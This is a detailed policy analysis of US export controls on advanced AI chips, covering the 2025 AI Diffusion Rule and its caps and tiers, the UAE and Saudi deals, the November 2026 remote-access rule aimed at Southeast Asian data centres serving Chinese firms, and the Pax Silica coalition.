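Most countries only buy AI chips and have no chipmaking machines to withhold or minerals to retaliate with. Since 2025, the United States has tried two ways of deciding how many chips they get. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set published limits for every country. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and instead bargained with individual governments, especially the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

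### Three groups of countries

In the rule's preamble, BIS said that advanced AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic benefits in the hands of vetted users under secure conditions (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It therefore required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and made the licence easy or hard to get depending on the country.

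The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), names 18 partners that faced almost no limits: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. Their companies could import chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to barred users. Licence applicants could expect a refusal for China, Macau, Russia and 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country fell into a middle group with a national cap.

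Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the location of a company's headquarters mattered as much as the location of its data centre. A Polish company with a data centre in Berlin would have needed licences that a German company in the same city would not have needed.

### Working out one country's cap

Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. National Law Review (2026) puts an Nvidia H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the cap for Poland was:

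790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Poland could have bought only about 14,600 of Nvidia's B300s, which are rated at 54,000 TPP each. Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and neither did weaker models such as the H20, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would have refused further applications.

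Companies had several ways to import more than the cap allowed.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts towards the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country to 2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gives the US security assurances | Up to 1,580 million per country to 2027 | 100,000 | Yes |
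| National validated end user, a vetted company | 633 million per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user, a vetted company from the top group | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

These exceptions mattered more than the cap. Ten Polish buyers could have imported 807 million TPP by the end of 2027, slightly more than the cap, without a licence if each had placed the largest permitted small order every year. One vetted company could have held more than six times the cap. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, although it would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the top group.

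The national cap therefore limited mainly large buyers that had not gone through American vetting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the separate company limits as an incentive for foreign firms, such as the Emirati AI company G42, to adopt American standards.

Those standards required a vetted company to keep its server rooms windowless and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also had to report the number of chips at each site twice a year. Companies with national status had to show that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. They also had to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and their governments needed an arrangement with Washington.

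### Controls on finished models

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and would normally refuse licences to companies from outside the top group.

Each stronger open model could raise this threshold and free some closed models from control, because a closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model. Anyone could still publish a model's weights, and customers abroad could still use a controlled model over a network.

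The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended American export controls from chips to the weights of some models trained on them. For example, a Swiss laboratory that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in Zurich would have needed American permission to send the weights to a company in India.

### Objections from the middle group

The AI Diffusion Rule placed seventeen EU members, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece, in its middle group. Members of the European Parliament argued that this endangered the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

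The 17 caps together came to about 850,000 H100s, so European countries were unlikely to run out soon. They complained about status and planning. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025) reports that Poland expected to use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, fewer than 5,000 H100s. But Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, said arbitrary American decisions made it hard to plan further ahead.

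BIS's official test for the top group was strong export controls and policies close to those of the United States. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) found this test hard to reconcile with the exclusion of many EU members, Israel and Switzerland. All EU members apply the same list of dual-use goods, so the difference between Germany and the excluded Poland could only lie in enforcement or foreign policy. An analyst interviewed by Euronews (2025) suggested that some EU members were excluded because they were less advanced in AI, and thought this short-sighted because Portugal might want large data centres in five years.

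Poland raised the matter with the American ambassador on the day the rule was published, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025). Poland's deputy prime minister raised it with Vice President JD Vance in February. A news story reposted by Froggyweb quotes Standerski as saying that the outgoing administration could give no specific reason for Poland's placement under the rule, and that he saw "a big chance" that Poland would be moved up under the new administration.

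India objected partly because its cap was the same as Malta's, which works out at one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 11 Maltese. The cap did not limit all imports, since Sahu and Rao (2025) count four ways for India to obtain chips in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced chips?* But most of the other routes meant relying on American cloud companies or submitting to American vetting. In *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025), the Takshashila Institution complained that the United States was treating the middle group as followers instead of partners.

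The Gulf states had the most to lose, since they planned to build far more than the cap allowed. The newspaper The National (2025) listed the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the affected countries and reported Nvidia's complaint that officials had drafted the rule in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that country quotas would hit mainstream computing products as well as the most dangerous uses. American chipmakers stood to lose sales, but they were right that the rule covered many ordinary commercial buyers.

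### From non-enforcement to rescission

The national caps never limited any shipments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricts remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the country caps and the control on model weights but kept an exception for companies that manufacture chips. BIS also kept the wider foreign direct product rule, which now covers advanced chips made abroad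 whatever their destination.

That last provision is the most important surviving part of the Diffusion Rule for importing states. Poland, India and Switzerland can again buy chips without a location-based licence. But American law still applies to the chips, so BIS can restrict another country by adding it to a list, as it did the same day for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

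President Trump arrived in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day BIS abandoned the rule. Nvidia announced that it would sell Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, 18,000 of its GB300 chips, and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for 2.5 million chips.

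Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

In return, the UAE agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil. It had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May and raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion in November. These pledges cover many industries and would be hard to fulfil. The UAE's would require about a quarter of the country's output each year for a decade.

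Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements because American officials worried about diversion to China and wanted firm Emirati investments first. The first approvals, in the autumn of 2025, were for American companies operating in the UAE. Microsoft said in November that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and Humain.

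| Buyer | Plan announced or reported in May 2025 | Licences announced in November 2025 | Approximate TPP of the licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 1,890 million |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Several hundred thousand over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 1,890 million |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Part of 400,000 a year for American companies | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 300 million |

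The TPP figures count each GB300 as one B300 and each A100 as 4,992 TPP. They measure what the licences allow, and actual deliveries may be smaller.

G42's licence was for well over twice the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole UAE. But under the abandoned rule, G42 could have held 1,899 million TPP in the UAE in the first quarter of 2026 as a vetted company, almost exactly what it got through diplomacy. If G42 received the 100,000 chips a year in the reported plan, the deal would be much more generous than the rule, since one year's delivery would exceed the rule's limit for 2027.

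The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November licences. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments to secure $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024. But the two governments did not publish the text of their agreement, so outsiders cannot compare its conditions with the detailed ones in the Diffusion Rule.

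As of late 2026, the Gulf states still need American approval for each large chip purchase. The November 2026 rule restores the older licence requirement for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also covers their data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The UAE has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains, but membership does not guarantee chips.

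### What importing states want and what they can offer

A steady supply of chips matters more to an importer than a large first delivery. A data centre takes years to plan, and its owner must buy land, power and cooling before the chips arrive. Chips also need replacing within a few years, so a government that builds its AI industry on American hardware has to keep asking for more.

Many importers also want computing power that their own companies control. The reported Emirati plan would send 500,000 chips a year to the UAE, but only a fifth would go to G42. American owners would control the rest, and the US government could order them to change how they used those chips. This arrangement reassures American officials but leaves the UAE with less control than it wants.

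Finally, importers want to keep trading with China. China is a major buyer of Gulf oil, and Huawei sells networking and cloud services in the region. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for vetted companies would have blocked part of this trade, and G42 gave up some of it voluntarily.

The Gulf states can offer American AI companies the capital and electricity they need. American data-centre projects often wait years for a grid connection, while Abu Dhabi can build power plants and data centres together. India can offer engineers and a huge market, but little ready cash. Poland has little to offer that Washington could not get elsewhere.

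Enforcement is a less obvious source of bargaining power. American inspectors cannot search a warehouse in Dubai without Emirati consent, but local customs officers can. A trading hub that smugglers might use can therefore bargain by offering to help with enforcement, which a country with little chip trade cannot do. An agreement that rewards only the hubs would give other countries little reason to police their exports.

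The importer must weigh the cost of American conditions against the risk that supply will stop. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to it, and accepting the conditions costs 6, which it cannot recover. If *s* is the chance that the supply continues, the bargain is worthwhile when

10*s* > 6, or *s* > 60%.

If the importer could instead get Chinese chips worth 2 without conditions, *s* would have to exceed 80%. Doubts about Washington therefore make even a weak Chinese alternative more attractive.

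### Chinese chips as an alternative

Critics of the Diffusion Rule often warned that it would drive importers to China. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reports this fear among Polish industry experts. The Trump administration shared it, and on the day it dropped the rule, it tried to make Huawei's chips legally risky to use. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg use softer wording, saying that using the chips "risks violating" the controls. Under either wording, Washington could object to chips that importers bought from China as well as those they bought from Nvidia.

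Huawei had few chips to sell abroad. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips there. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small numbers of chips, in the low thousands, to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not yet concluded a deal. By the end of 2025, Huawei had not confirmed a large foreign sale.

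Huawei was a limited alternative for countries capped by the Diffusion Rule. To replace one country's cap of 790 million TPP, it would have had to supply about 62,000 of its 910C chips, a fifth of the 300,000 Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis forecast for all of 2026. Supplying five countries at that level would have used the entire output and left none for Chinese companies.

Chinese AI models are a more realistic alternative. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that caps would encourage middle-group countries to build on open models, where Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are prominent. Importers can download these models and run them on whatever chips they have. Wider use of Chinese models would weaken American influence over software even if Nvidia kept the hardware market, and a control on closed American weights could weaken it further. Chinese chips could also become a serious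 option later if Huawei's output grows faster than Chinese demand.

### A general rule against individual deals

As written, the Diffusion Rule was more predictable than the Gulf agreements. A company could read the cap, the security requirements and its own limit for each quarter up to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes this as a three-year roadmap, though it gives no figures for later years. But the outgoing administration issued the rule in its last week without its successor's support, and the rule lasted four months. The Gulf agreements have lasted longer, perhaps because the president who made them is still in office. They give an importer little protection if he changes his mind or his successor disagrees.

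Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor the individual deals treated countries fairly. The rule gave every country in the middle group the same cap regardless of its population or its record on export controls, and it did not explain how a country could join the top group. It did, however, hold Poland and the UAE to the same published conditions. Under individual deals, the size of a country's investments in the United States can matter as much as how well it protects the chips. This puts poor countries at a disadvantage even if their customs officers are honest, because they cannot pledge a trillion dollars.

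The AI Diffusion Rule's security checks were strict for large vetted companies and lax for small buyers. Someone with 20 apparently unrelated shell companies could have tried to obtain 34,000 H100s a year through small orders, with only certificates and notices to BIS as a check. Individual licences let officials examine each buyer, and a few large campuses are easier to watch than many small ones. But large campuses also concentrate the risk, because hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would already be in the UAE if relations with it broke down.

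When chip exports are negotiated in individual deals, a government that might buy from Huawei can ask Washington for better terms, so it has a reason to keep that option available. Under a general rule with fixed limits, the same threat gains it nothing unless Washington is willing to rewrite the rule. The UAE had already used its ties with China as leverage when G42 gave up Huawei equipment in return for investment from Microsoft. Other governments could copy the tactic without intending to depend on Huawei.

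The rule's worst faults were in how it sorted countries, and BIS could have fixed them while keeping the published security standards. BIS could have treated the EU as one market and stated what a country had to do to move up a tier. Poland, which expected to use less than a tenth of its limit, would have gained the certainty it wanted, and American officials would have had to approve few additional chips.

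## Southeast Asian data centres and the US rule of November 2026

For eighteen months after the United States gave up its national caps, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand could import advanced AI chips without an American licence. Chinese companies legally rented many of those chips, and American officials suspected that others were being smuggled into China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences to send advanced chips to these four countries and Brazil. It also limits how much computing power any data centre in the world may provide to Chinese companies.

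### Sales, installed chips, rentals and diversion

In the financial year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Companies handle their invoices in Singapore and have the servers delivered elsewhere, so the billing figure overstates Singapore's use of AI chips, and large sales billed there are not in themselves a sign of smuggling.

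Malaysia built the most data-centre capacity. Singapore is short of land and electricity and stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, so developers moved to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Thailand received $9 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, more than twice as much as Malaysia in that period, according to UN figures in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026) reports that Indonesia took in $10.7 billion between January and September 2026 in a category that consists largely of data centres. These sums include land, buildings and power supplies, so they are a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

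Much of the demand came from Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips at home. Until November 2026, a data centre in the region could legally rent those chips to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent (The Straits Times, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). At 2 kilowatts per chip, that half could power 350,000 AI chips, but a lot of it runs ordinary cloud services. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says instead that Western cloud companies dominate and use the capacity mostly for themselves. The government doesn't yet have the customer data to determine which account is right.

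Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If the forecast was roughly right, legal rentals would have provided more than four times as much compute as smuggling, and stopping every smuggled shipment would still have left most of the compute from these two sources in place.

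### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres around the region. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that it allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of them to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. The allegations remain unproven, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

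The case became a political scandal on 8 November, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. BIS released its rule eight days later. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal drove the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Lawyers had expected such a rule for some time, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content.

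Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server sales. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, says her government learned only around June 2025 that BIS was also interested and wanted to check the equipment after delivery. She says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore then asked for American help, especially in getting information from the server maker Supermicro, but received very little. Washington was asking other countries to police its controls, but US agencies and companies were slow to share the information those countries needed.

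Officials in Indonesia and Malaysia have given conflicting accounts. The Straits Times reported that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without AI chips. The police confirmed the request but said they had not searched anything, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking customs records. Johari says in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* that he has seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants re-exported chips.

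On 23 November, Washington put Megaspeed and related companies on its trade blacklist, a step that requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. BIS also judges that all five countries in the new rule pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases of the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. Weak laws partly explain this, since Indonesia has no dedicated export control law and Thailand has not fully put its system into effect. But the rule also covers Singapore and Malaysia, which do have such laws.

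### Licences for five countries

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case. It considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what its government does about export controls.

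The rule also allows the US to act against countries that tolerate evasion. Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) lists the possible measures as import restrictions, controls on more kinds of chip and a lower status in the American export system. The commerce secretary can add other countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

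Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence. Their suppliers must instead report each month who received the chips, who owns the recipient, and the chips' quantity and TPP. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to decide on a licence.

### The worldwide control on data centres

The second part of the rule covers all data centres outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other places under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, and to subsidiaries of any of these companies. American cloud companies get no exemption here, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

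| Data centre | Licence to receive advanced chips? | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| German-owned, in Germany | No | Yes |

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later takes on enough to exceed the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs permission. The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shopper or social media user sees. It does not cover systems that generate text or images.

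Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a customer from another country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company.

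These checks will be hardest for colocation operators, which provide space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. They often don't know who ends up using the chips, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing what they do know. An honest operator could lose its supply because it can't answer an exporter's questions.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS's depleted staff can process applications. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January, which leaves operators about four weeks to adapt to any changes it makes in response.

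### How many chips the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A data centre could provide Chinese companies with about 220 of Nvidia's B300s, at 54,000 TPP each. VOA's figure of about 330 "more advanced chips" works out to about 36,000 TPP per chip, which matches a B200.

The limit concerns the computing power that Chinese companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s rents 400 to one Chinese company and 400 to another. On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds the two together:

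800 × 15,800 = 12,640,000 TPP

The operator would need a licence, even though neither customer exceeds the limit alone. Separate sites count as one data centre if a network links them so that they share work.

By industry standards, 760 chips is a small number. They would draw at most about 1.5 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, and are far too few to train the largest models in a reasonable time. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a long training run, the chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling models.

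But a company can train a capable model with less. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the 2024 model on which it built R1. An H800 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so 760 H100s could have finished that run in about five months. The limit is low enough to cover serious model developers, but it will also cover Chinese banks and game companies that rent a few hundred new chips for ordinary business.

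### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and in November BIS issued a rule on remote access without it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

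BIS has a good legal case for controlling new shipments, since it already made licences depend on the buyer's intended use in October 2022. Its case is weaker for chips already in a Malaysian data centre, since the chips don't move when a Chinese customer logs in. Calling a change of use a "transfer" is a way to cover those chips, but the text of the law may not support it. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

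BIS also says that an older regulation on sending chips "for" a Chinese company always applied when such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that read the regulation differently "should" now report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Nvidia already limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, which keeps them just below BIS's threshold.

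Few foreign operators are likely to test this in court. American export law largely shields BIS from such challenges, and an operator that sued would still need BIS's permission for its next order. Congress could settle the question by passing the bill, but if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January, the next Congress must start again.

### What the governments said

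Singapore offered to cooperate but kept to its own law. It does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, but Teo promised action against those that break Singapore's. The Megaspeed case fits this policy because a false declaration is an offence in Singapore whatever American rules require. The government can therefore help American investigators and make deliveries easier for them to check without enforcing US export controls. On 17 November, Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, discussed how to preserve "trusted access" to American technology for legitimate users and agreed to work on practical arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.

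Malaysia went further. Johari said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules, and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve firms that Washington had blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American ones or send them through the country. It now plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips subject to US export controls they import.

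The disclosure rules may come too late for the American deadline. The digital ministry expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027, and the trade ministry is still collecting information about Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari also wants Washington to vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. The request is fair, given how little Singapore learned about Megaspeed from the American side.

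Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, first stressed that her country was nonaligned and had broken no international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). By 27 November, she had announced talks with Washington and a common position for all ministries. Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that she also asked data centres to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China, and would examine data centres more closely.

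Brazil set up a task force to measure the rule's effects. The country's software industry association complained that the exemption for American-owned companies could create unequal competition, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). The complaint is justified, since two data centres in São Paulo with the same customers and security would face different rules if only one were American-owned.

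China called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in its trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. It threatened countermeasures against the United States, but in May 2025 it had also warned that anyone who helped carry out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could face legal liability in China, as Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reported. If China took the same approach to the new rule, a Malaysian operator could break Chinese law by turning away a customer to satisfy BIS.

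### Why importing states comply

Southeast Asian governments cooperate mainly because they cannot replace American chips. Huawei has few chips to spare, and a data centre without new ones loses its customers within a few years. The four countries also compete for the same investors, so one that defied Washington might lose projects to its neighbours.

The United States also has influence through trade. When Malaysia introduced its export permits in July 2025, it faced a 25% American tariff and warnings about goods passing through the country, Wong writes in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. A Malaysian investment bank hoped the permits would "placate the US" in talks about chip supplies, according to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*.

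The expected economic damage to Malaysia as a whole is modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Malaysian economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so it could bear even that loss. Individual companies are more exposed. YTL Power, whose group runs data centres as an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value within days as investors worried about its links to Megaspeed.

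In an invented example, a data centre earns 10 a year, half of it from Chinese companies, and its chips will last four more years. If it ignores the rule and gets no new chips, it earns 40 over those four years and then closes, though it might earn less because Washington could also cut off spare parts. If it drops its Chinese customers and keeps renewing its chips, its income depends on how much of the empty capacity it can rent to others.

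| Share of the empty capacity rented to others | Income per year | Years until total income reaches 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 |
| Half | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| All | 10 | 4 |

Even an operator with other customers waiting gains nothing from complying for the first four years, until its old chips would have worn out. An operator that cannot replace its Chinese customers must trust the United States to keep supplying chips for at least eight years. The cost of new chips would lengthen both periods.

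That trust has already suffered. After the rule took effect, Nvidia had partners such as Dell and Supermicro stop shipping AI servers to all four Southeast Asian countries while they worked out how to comply, according to The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN’s AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026). Pontianak Post's *NVIDIA Tahan Chip, Proyek AI Indonesia Terancam Mandek* (2026) reports that, as of 26 November, buyers had no date for deliveries to resume. The halt also affected companies not suspected of anything. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, which could discourage the investors the rule exempts.

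Governments will have less reason to keep cooperating if their legitimate buyers still wait months for licences. Chinese retaliation could also discourage them. Okun and Viterale note in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Beijing has retaliated against South Korean, Australian and Japanese companies in political disputes. China is a far larger customer for the region than its data centres alone suggest, so even limited retaliation could cost more than CIMB's worst case.

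More Chinese chips for export would weaken the American position as well. The four governments could also negotiate together for faster licences, equal treatment for local companies and a clear standard for leaving the list. A researcher at a Jakarta think tank recommends that Indonesia coordinate with its neighbours, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. But the first government to reach its own arrangement with Washington would have an advantage in attracting data centres, and Singapore is already working on such an arrangement.

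## Pax Silica, a coalition without binding export rules

Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") is a US-led group of countries that have promised to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Singapore was one of its seven founders and signed the group's latest declaration on 15 November 2026. Within a day, BIS released the rule that requires a licence to send Singapore advanced chips. Members do not have to restrict their own exports, and membership does not exempt them from American restrictions.

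The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the founding text, which is about a page long. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", resist dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate on investment security. The text does not mention export controls by name. The closest passage calls for cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each country with its own policy.

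### Who has joined

The Netherlands and the UAE attended the first summit but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended as guests. Membership then grew quickly.

| Date | New signatories of the founding declaration |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
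| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, Kazakhstan |
| July 2026 | Italy |

That makes 26 countries and the EU. Published counts differ slightly, probably because some leave out the EU or the newest members. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories in August. It also lists 35 countries that signed a separate statement on wider access to AI, but signing that statement does not make a country a member.

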